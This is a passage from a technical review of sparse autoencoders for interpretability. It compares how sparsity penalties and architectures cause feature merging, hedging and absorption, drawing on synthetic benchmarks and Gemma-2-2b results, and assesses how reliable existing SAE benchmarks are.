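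Experiments that change frequency while keeping the dependence fixed are harder to find. In the closest one, Chanin and colleagues used the Matryoshka autoencoder that gives the parent's latent a separate, weighted loss. They changed the firing probabilities of the three children from 0.15 each to 0.02, 0.2 and 0.5, but each child could still fire only when the parent did. The best loss weight fell from 0.25 to about 0.17, and it no longer suited every child. The parent's latent took on a little of the most frequent child, as in hedging, and its encoder subtracted a little of the rarest, as in absorption. So frequency can affect which of the two problems occurs, even when the hierarchy and the training objective are the same.

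Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, ran a much larger test with L1, using 256 features in 64 dimensions. The main variable was the share of the 128 feature pairs that formed a parent and child. An ordinary feature fired on one input in 32, but a child fired on only one in 1,024, so adding hierarchies also made more features rare. Plascencia notes this confound and proposes a control with matched frequencies, but hasn't run it.

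The share of hierarchies had almost no effect on how well latents matched features. In 200 runs and another 3,300 with a faster training method, no autoencoder recovered all the features, and none contained a merged pair.

This doesn't show that the latents were clean, because Plascencia counts a latent as merged only if it lies within 0.05 of a combination of exactly two features. In the 200 main runs, the median similarity between a planted feature and its closest latent was only about 0.5 to 0.7, and latents were active 10 to 28 times as often as features. Most of these latents were probably mixtures of many features, which the definition excludes. The experiment can't show how hierarchy affects otherwise well-recovered features, because the autoencoders never recovered the features well.

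Evidence from a language model is also weak. Jin and colleagues compared absorption with frequency for the 26 first-letter features in a BatchTopK autoencoder for Gemma-2-2b. More frequent letters had slightly more absorption. The rank correlation was 0.40 (p = 0.041), but the ordinary correlation was 0.30 and not significant (p = 0.135). Rare letters such as Q, J and X had absorption rates below 0.1. However, a common letter begins more words, and each word could have a latent that absorbs the letter's feature, so the trend may reflect the number of these child latents rather than frequency.

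Two synthetic designs could provide better evidence. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (2025) combines firing rates of 2% and 20% with different magnitudes, but each feature fires independently, so it covers only the uncorrelated case. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set firing rates and correlations separately in the *SynthSAEBench* generator, which would allow the missing experiment. That experiment would need care, because the same correlation between the generator's random draws produces a weaker correlation between firings when the features are rare.

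### Merging with one latent and no sparsity term

The clearest case of merging without a sparsity penalty uses the earlier data, in which f1 fires alone on 40% of inputs, both features fire on 40%, and neither fires on 20%. Suppose the autoencoder has one latent, tied weights and no offsets. If the latent points along a direction l of length one, it reconstructs x as (l·x)l, with a squared error of

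‖x‖² − (l·x)²

Let θ be the angle between l and f1, so that l = cos θ · f1 + sin θ · f2. Averaged over the inputs, the error is

0.6 − 0.2 cos 2θ − 0.4 sin 2θ

This is lowest when tan 2θ = 2, at an angle of about 32 degrees, which gives l ≈ 0.85 f1 + 0.53 f2.

| Direction of the latent | Error when f1 fires alone | Error when both fire | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0 | 1 | 0.400 |
| f1 and f2 in equal parts | 0.50 | 0 | 0.200 |
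| 0.85 f1 + 0.53 f2 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.153 |
| f2 | 1 | 1 | 0.800 |

Squared error alone is therefore enough to merge the features. At θ = 0, the error falls with a slope of twice the joint rate, so the direction f1 would be best only if the features never fired together. With a decoder offset, the latent still mixes the features, but in different proportions. The lowest error is then 0.111, and the latent contains more f2 than f1.

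Sparsity penalties hardly affect whether the latent points along f1 or along the mixture. The latent fires on 80% of inputs either way, so the L0 penalty is the same. The L1 penalty is slightly higher for the mixture, 0.89λ compared with 0.80λ, but at λ = 0.1 this difference cancels less than 4% of the mixture's reduction in error.

Chanin and colleagues calculated loss curves for two similar cases, each with L1 coefficients of 0 and 0.1. The parent was active on 40% of inputs in both cases, and the child was present on a quarter of those inputs in one case and three quarters in the other. The lowest loss always came from a latent that mixed the two features, and changing the coefficient didn't change the best mixture. By the formula above, the best latent contains about 0.30 parts child to one part parent in the first case and 0.85 in the second. The joint rate therefore has a large effect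 on how much the features merge.

### What a stronger L1 penalty can remove

In the trained one-latent autoencoders, L1 helped keep f2 out of the latent only when the features were positively correlated. Some f2 remained at a coefficient of 0.001, but none did at 0.1. Chanin and colleagues explain that a latent whose encoder contains some f2 also fires on the 7.5% of inputs where f2 appears alone, which raises the penalty.

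When the features are negatively correlated, the encoder subtracts f2 instead. The latent then doesn't fire on f2 alone, and it fires slightly less strongly when both features are present. A stronger L1 penalty does not favor removing this negative component.

This explanation only concerns the encoder. In the positively correlated case, a latent's encoder could detect pure f1 while its decoder wrote f1 plus about 0.1 parts f2. This latent would fire no more often than one with pure f1 in both the encoder and decoder, and the total loss would be slightly lower. The reported recovery at 0.1 is therefore cleaner than the loss seems to require. A JumpReLU threshold could similarly stop the latent from firing on f2 alone while its decoder stayed mixed.

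Adding a second latent worked better than strengthening the penalty and let the autoencoder recover both correlated pairs. For the positive pair, adding the latent worked even at a coefficient of 0.001, where the single latent had been mixed.

Having enough latents doesn't guarantee recovery, however. The autoencoders in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* had one latent per feature, and most of them failed to recover the features. In one of Plascencia's comparisons, which had 256 features, increasing the dictionary from 256 to 512 latents raised the share of features with a close match of their own from 0.1% to only 3.6%. This was the largest improvement in that measure in the main runs.

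### Hedging in language models

To measure hedging without knowing the true features, Chanin and colleagues copied a trained autoencoder and added 64 latents to the copy. They trained both versions on another 250 million tokens, then compared the old latents' decoder directions between the two. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that gained its own latent in the copy, the old latent should have lost that part there. Their *hedging degree* is the average size of the difference between the old latents' decoder directions, measured along the new latents' directions, minus the same measurement along random directions.

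On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, the hedging degree was much higher in dictionaries with 4,096 or fewer latents than in wider ones, and it stayed above zero at every width tested, from 128 to 65,536 latents. L0 had a much smaller effect than width over a range of about 5 to 200, although a very low L0 seemed to increase hedging with BatchTopK.

The effect of width is probably overstated. Adding 64 latents enlarges the smallest dictionary by half but the largest by only 0.1%. Each new latent probably affects only a few related old ones, but the hedging degree averages over all the old latents, so it would fall with width even if each affected latent changed just as much. Adding latents in proportion to dictionary size would be a fairer test.

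BatchTopK also appeared to cause more hedging than L1, one of the few results here that favor L1. Chanin and colleagues suggest that L1 removes some positive mixing, as it did with one latent. But the standard BatchTopK runs used a budget of 25, while the L1 autoencoders had an L0 of about 50, so the tighter budget may explain part of the difference.

In a separate case study, they added a single latent to an L1 autoencoder with 8,192 latents. The new latent fired on code that loads style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking style sheets. This fits with a general latent having contained part of a more specific feature.

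### The right L0 depends on the width

A narrow dictionary can't represent every feature, so it needs fewer active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 25 latents on their 50 correlated features. Representing the 25 most frequent features should minimise reconstruction error, so they took the right L0 to be the average number of those features that were active. This was 7.6, compared with 11 for all 50.

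Among the sparsity budgets tested, from 1 to 20, the latents were cleanest near 7.6, where decoder overlap was also lowest. Even at that budget, the latents contained parts of the 25 features that had no latent of their own, so adjusting the budget doesn't remove hedging.

(Like the 11, the 7.6 is about 11% higher than the published firing probabilities imply, so the actual rates were probably higher by the same proportion throughout.)

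Halving the number of latents lowered the right L0 by only about 31%, because the features that lost their latents were the rare ones. An L0 of 9 would be too high for the narrow dictionary and too low for the full one. Comparing dictionaries of different widths at the same L0 therefore also changes how far that L0 is from the right value. This could explain part of the increase in absorption with width, since a fixed L0 falls further below the right value as the dictionary grows.

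### Telling hedging from absorption

Both problems produce decoder directions that mix features, but they leave different traces elsewhere.

| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Does the mixed-in feature have its own latent? | no | yes |
| Encoder and decoder of an affected latent | contain a similar mixture | differ |
| Does the parent's latent fire when the child is present? | yes | no, or only weakly |
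| Effect of more latents | less hedging | more absorption |

A quick check is the cosine similarity between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. A high value counts against strong absorption but is compatible with hedging. Zhang and colleagues describe hedging as a mismatch between encoder and decoder, and rule it out in the small language model Pythia-160m because the median similarity was 0.94. That value doesn't rule out hedging as defined by Chanin and colleagues, who introduced the term. It doesn't completely rule out absorption either, since a similarity of 0.94 corresponds to a degree of absorption of about 0.36 in the earlier example with a parent and one child.

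A more reliable test is to add latents and continue training. If the parent's latent had been hedging, its decoder should lose the part that now belongs to a new latent. If the new latent instead causes absorption, the parent's encoder should start to subtract the child's direction while its decoder stays the same. A sparsity budget that is too small can also mix features in the decoder, so a useful control is to raise the budget while keeping the original number of latents. If only adding latents shrinks the mixture, the dictionary was too narrow.

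## The penalties compared on a large synthetic benchmark

The clearest results so far come from data with at most 50 planted features, where experimenters could vary one cause of merging or absorption at a time. In a language model, these causes probably act together. SynthSAEBench, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso released in February 2026, therefore combines hierarchy, correlation and a shortage of latents in one dataset of 16,384 features. Combining them makes it harder to tell why a particular latent is wrong, but researchers can compare L1, BatchTopK and JumpReLU at the same L0 with known features.

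### What the benchmark plants

The features have random directions in 768 dimensions, so they overlap slightly. A feature's largest cosine similarity with any other feature averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2b. Firing rates range from 40% down to 0.05%, with a few common features and many rare ones. The true L0 is 34.

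About two thirds of the features form 128 trees. Each tree has three levels below its root, and every feature above the bottom level has four children. Siblings never fire together, just as one animal can't be both a dog and a bird. Roots fire most often, and firing rates fall with each level below them.

The recommended autoencoder has only 4,096 latents. The last column below, calculated from these settings, shows which features the autoencoder would cover if it learned the most frequent ones.

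| Level | Planted features | Among the 4,096 most frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Roots | 128 | 128 |
| Children | 512 | 512 |
| Grandchildren | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Great-grandchildren | 8,192 | 1,408 |
| Outside any tree | 5,504 | 0 |

In this case, 1,696 grandchildren would have latents while none of their own children did. Each of those latents could lower the reconstruction error by also representing some of the missing children, so the design builds in hedging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this design because they expect autoencoders for language models to be too narrow as well.

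The design also encourages absorption. A child's magnitude rises and falls with its parent's, so their ratio varies only with the child's random draw, typically by about an eighth. A single latent can therefore represent parent and child together almost exactly, and this is when an L0 penalty most rewards absorption.

The right L0 for such a narrow dictionary is below 34. If the firing rates follow the stated power law, half to two thirds of the features active on an average input are among the 4,096 most frequent, so the right L0 is roughly 17 to 23. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that 25 worked well for most types of autoencoder.

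### Matching L0 across the types

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each type of autoencoder at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds per value and 200 million samples per run. BatchTopK sets L0 directly, but L1 and JumpReLU need a suitable λ to reach the target L0. The controller mentioned earlier finds this λ by changing it by up to 0.03% after every batch. These small changes can add up to a large one over the roughly 195,000 batches in a run.

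For L1, λ rises from zero over the first third of training, and then the controller takes over. The JumpReLU autoencoders use the original L0 penalty, but their bandwidth relative to the inputs is about 36 times that of the original recipe.

### Two designs that change more than the penalty

The benchmark also includes Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit autoencoders. Neither is simply another way of charging for activity.

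The Matryoshka version keeps BatchTopK's budget but changes the reconstruction error to the sum of four errors, computed with the first 128 latents, the first 512, the first 2,048 and all 4,096. The earlier example, where f1 fires alone on 40% of inputs and with f2 on another 40%, illustrates the effect. Suppose there are two latents, and the loss adds the error with the first latent alone to the error with both. The values below are calculated for this case without offsets.

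| Decoder directions | First latent alone | Both latents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1; f2 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| f1; f1 + f2 (absorption) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| f1 + f2; f1 − f2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

BatchTopK with a sufficient budget gives all three dictionaries the same loss, because each reconstructs the data exactly. The Matryoshka loss is highest for the absorbed dictionary, whose first latent is inactive when both features are present. It is lowest for the third dictionary, in which both latents are mixtures, but this dictionary has a lower loss than separate latents only if f2 is present more than a third of the time that f1 is. In the benchmark, the four siblings are equally common and exclude one another, so each can be present at most a quarter of the time that their parent is, and the Matryoshka loss favors this kind of even mixing less.

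A Matching Pursuit autoencoder replaces the encoder. It starts with the whole input as the remainder r and repeats two steps k times:

1. Choose the latent whose decoder direction l has the largest product l · r.
2. Add (l · r)l to the reconstruction and subtract it from r.

In Matching Pursuit, each latent detects and reconstructs with the same direction, as with tied weights. Tied weights prevented the absorbed pair in the earlier example with k = 2 because both latents fired whenever both features were present. Here, however, the combined latent fires first, at 1.41, and leaves nothing for the parent's latent to detect. The reconstruction is exact, so this design allows absorption without a mismatch between encoder and decoder.

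### Scores by type

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured explained variance (the share of input variation that the reconstruction captures), MCC and F1. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained another 35 autoencoders of the same five types at seven L0 values, using the recommended settings.

| Type | Reconstruction | MCC and F1 | F1 as L0 rises from 15 to 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
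| L1 | poor | poor | falls |
| BatchTopK | intermediate | intermediate | falls |
| JumpReLU | close to BatchTopK | close to BatchTopK | falls |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | poor | best | peaks at about 25 to 30 |
| Matching Pursuit | best | poor | falls |

The two extreme types nearly swap places when ranked by latent quality instead of reconstruction. This agrees with the earlier finding that a dictionary can reconstruct well because its latents are wrong.

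BatchTopK and JumpReLU had almost identical F1 scores at an L0 of 20 and 25, and similar MCC and reconstruction. BatchTopK uses a budget with a shared threshold and JumpReLU uses a penalty with a threshold for each latent, but neither difference seems to matter much at these L0 values. On Gemma-2-2b, the two methods also differed mainly at higher L0.

L1's low scores are harder to interpret. MCC depends only on a latent's direction, and F1 depends only on when the latent fires, so shrinkage doesn't directly lower either score. More merging could lower both. But L1 autoencoders also have no threshold to block weak mistaken activations, and these would lower F1 even if every decoder direction were correct.

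Matryoshka had the highest F1, about 0.88. For comparison, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a supervised linear classifier for each of the 4,096 most frequent features. These classifiers reached an average F1 of 0.974, so one direction per feature is enough to detect these features from the activations. The comparison slightly favours the classifiers, which had labels and a threshold tuned to maximise F1. The autoencoder's score also averages over latents, several of which may track the same feature.

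Matryoshka may also have benefited from a match between its first error term, which uses 128 latents, and the dataset's 128 trees. Since the 128 roots are also the most frequent features, this term favors roughly one latent per root. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested a deeper hierarchy, with two children per feature and six levels below the root, and Matryoshka again had the best MCC and F1. But that dataset also had 128 roots. Changing the number of roots while keeping the first error term at 128 latents would show how much the match helps.

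At an L0 of 15, many Matryoshka latents and some BatchTopK latents almost never fired. An additional loss for each part of the Matryoshka dictionary reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. L1 and Matching Pursuit had no such latents, so their lower scores must have other causes.

### Changing overlap, correlation, frequency and magnitude

To test how overlap between features affects the results, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 at an L0 of 25. Using fewer dimensions, which increases overlap, reduced the explained variance of every type except Matching Pursuit, which reconstructed the inputs better but had worse MCC and F1. They conclude that its more flexible encoder exploits accidental overlaps. After each subtraction, it can activate whichever latent happens to point towards the remainder, even if the corresponding feature is absent.

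Stronger correlations between features increased explained variance for every SAE type except Matryoshka, probably because Matryoshka had unused latents. F1 fell slightly, and MCC changed in no consistent direction. Merging should raise explained variance and lower F1, as happened here, but the effect was small.

One reason may be that the correlations were weak. According to the published recipe, the random draws for two features typically have a correlation of about 0.05 at the standard setting, compared with 0.4 in the five-feature experiment. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised the strength setting from its standard 0.1 to 0.25, but the recipe scales all correlations down when they become too large. By calculation, this limits the typical correlation to about 0.08, which the generator already reaches at a setting of about 0.13.

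They also varied the number of shared random factors behind the correlations from 1 to 100, which made almost no difference. Under their formula, this also raises the typical correlation about tenfold, from 0.006 to 0.06, although they describe it as changing the pattern of correlations but not their strength. Both tests therefore cover only weak correlations and provide little evidence about pairs that often fire together.

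To test the effect of frequency, they multiplied all the firing rates by the same factor and changed the target L0 in proportion. The ranking of the types stayed broadly the same, so it is unlikely to depend on the exact firing rates. Because all the rates changed together, the test doesn't show whether rare or common features merge more.

At an L0 of 25, raising the standard deviation of every feature's magnitude from 0.5 to 10, about twice the mean, improved MCC for every type but lowered F1 and explained variance. The paper suggests that strong activations make a feature's direction easier to learn, while weak ones are hard to distinguish from the overlap of other features.

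At high spread, L1 had the best MCC of the five types, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso couldn't explain. In the earlier comparison of planted features with diagonals, L1 stopped favoring the diagonals when many magnitudes were weak and a few were strong. This offers a partial explanation, since a wide spread could weaken the incentive to merge under L1. But it should also weaken that incentive under an L0 penalty, so it doesn't explain why L1 overtook JumpReLU.

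### A conflicting result for TopK

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested plain TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't include, on the same synthetic data with budgets below and above the true L0 of 34. The following scores are average cosine similarities between planted features and their closest latents.

| Type | L0 of 20 | L0 of 100 | Explained variance at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
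| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 | 0.947 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 | 0.891 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 | 0.889 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 | 0.840 |

TopK is far ahead, and Matryoshka ranks last instead of first. The other scores are also low, with MCC ranging from 0.56 to 0.79 across Chanin's 35 autoencoders.

For a dictionary of 4,096 latents, MCC averages over 4,096 one-to-one pairs, while the score in the table seems to average over all 16,384 features, several of which can share the same closest latent. This difference can't be the whole explanation, however. With 4,096 latents, an average over all features could hardly be much above 0.5, which is roughly what it would be if every latent were an equal mixture of four features. TopK's score of 0.825 is well above that.

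The autoencoders in the table were therefore probably wider. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports using the same settings as in its own synthetic test, which had one latent per feature, but doesn't state the width for this dataset. If the autoencoders had 16,384 latents, the scores include thousands of rare features that the narrower dictionaries have no room for. Matryoshka could then do well on frequent features and still come last overall.

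Training may also matter, because a rare feature needs many samples before its latent points in the right direction. The paper doesn't report the training length or the number of unused latents for these runs. TopK might leave fewer latents unused. It selects k latents for every input, so a weak latent can still fire and learn when an input has few strong features. Under BatchTopK, the same latent competes with strong activations from the whole batch.

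The paper attributes TopK's advantage to its fixed limit per input, which leaves fewer ways to represent the data. But the calculation with a decoder offset suggested that TopK should merge even independent features when that limit is too low, while BatchTopK shouldn't. TopK's higher score at an L0 of 20 doesn't refute this, because missing features can lower the score as well as merged ones. It does mean any extra merging was too small to cancel TopK's advantage.

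The conflict is unresolved. Training TopK with 4,096 latents and the benchmark's settings, then reporting MCC, F1 and unused latents, would show whether the difference comes from the activation function or the experimental design. Chanin didn't include TopK either.

### What MCC and F1 leave unclear

An MCC between 0.56 and 0.79 means that many latents are poorly aligned with their features, but MCC alone can't identify the cause. It could be absorption, hedging, a budget that is too small, or poor training that leaves a latent resembling no particular feature.

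Absorption lowers recall, which lowers F1, so Matryoshka's high F1 is consistent with less absorption. But recall also depended on L0 for all types, as it did on Gemma-2-2b.

The benchmark could be used to test for merging and absorption directly. For every parent and child that both have latents, one could count how often the parent's latent is inactive when the child is present, and check whether the child's decoder direction contains the parent. A separate count could cover parents whose children have no latents, where hedging is the likely cause. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report neither count, so they rank the penalties by overall recovery, not by merging or absorption.

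### Do the rankings hold on language models?

Absorption scores on language models partly match the ranking on the synthetic benchmark, where L1 did poorly and Matryoshka did best. L1 had the most absorption in *SAEBench* and in the comparisons by Korznikov and colleagues, and Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues found much less absorption with Matryoshka. However, these results come from separate experiments.

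Zhu and colleagues found TopK nearly tied with JumpReLU on absorption scores, so TopK's large advantage doesn't appear there. This doesn't contradict the table of TopK scores, because a method could recover more features without reducing absorption. But it suggests that TopK's lead in that table shouldn't count as evidence that TopK prevents absorption.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also doubts that TopK's advantage carries over to language models, using a test with partly random autoencoders. In one version, the decoder directions stay fixed at random values. In another, each direction can move only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Neither version can learn arbitrary new directions, yet both remained competitive with fully trained TopK autoencoders on Gemma-2-2b. The same was true of BatchTopK at an L0 of 160:

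| BatchTopK decoder | Explained variance | Probing accuracy with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Close to its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fixed at random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |

Causal editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, while leaving other facts unchanged. The small gaps show that a dictionary can score well without having learned the model's features. They don't show that trained latents are meaningless, and most of the differences across the full set of tests were statistically significant. The paper reports no absorption scores for these partly random autoencoders.

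### How reliable the language-model benchmarks are

Chanin tested six of *SAEBench*'s measures of overall quality. He reran each one on the same autoencoders with different random seeds, tracked scores during training and, where possible, compared them with true feature recovery on SynthSAEBench.

Two measures failed badly. *Spurious correlation removal* tests whether deleting a few latents can remove an unwanted association, such as one between gender and profession, from a classifier. A perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on this measure. *Targeted probe perturbation* tests whether deleting latents can damage the classifier for one profession without damaging those for others. At its usual setting, its correlation with MCC was about zero. When the tests deleted 500 latents, both scores fell during training, although reconstruction and most other measures improved.

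Sparse probing did better. On tasks involving features the dictionary had room for, its rank correlation with MCC ranged from 0.48 to 0.87, depending on the task and the number of latents. But with 16 latents, probing accuracy on single features exceeded 0.99 for almost every trained autoencoder, so it didn't separate good dictionaries from mediocre ones.

Sparse probing also does not test the decoder. When Chanin shuffled an autoencoder's decoder directions among its latents, average accuracy fell only from 0.858 to 0.857. A dictionary could therefore have badly merged decoder directions and still score well. The earlier probing results for JumpReLU and BatchTopK are thus limited evidence about merging, though those experiments also measured decoder overlap.

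Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder with three seeds each and computed 34 scores. Only seven scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction or the share of latents in use. A near-tie between two methods on a language model may therefore reflect the benchmark's limited ability to detect small differences. The near-tie between BatchTopK and JumpReLU on SynthSAEBench is more convincing because scores there varied little between seeds.

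Chanin didn't examine the absorption score because it diagnoses one failure instead of measuring overall quality. The five-seed comparison by Jin and colleagues gives some idea of how reliable the score is. It clearly separated BatchTopK with an overlap penalty from BatchTopK without one, but not the two kinds of overlap penalty from each other. Judging by those results, the gap between L1 and BatchTopK is probably real, while the small differences between TopK and JumpReLU could be noise.
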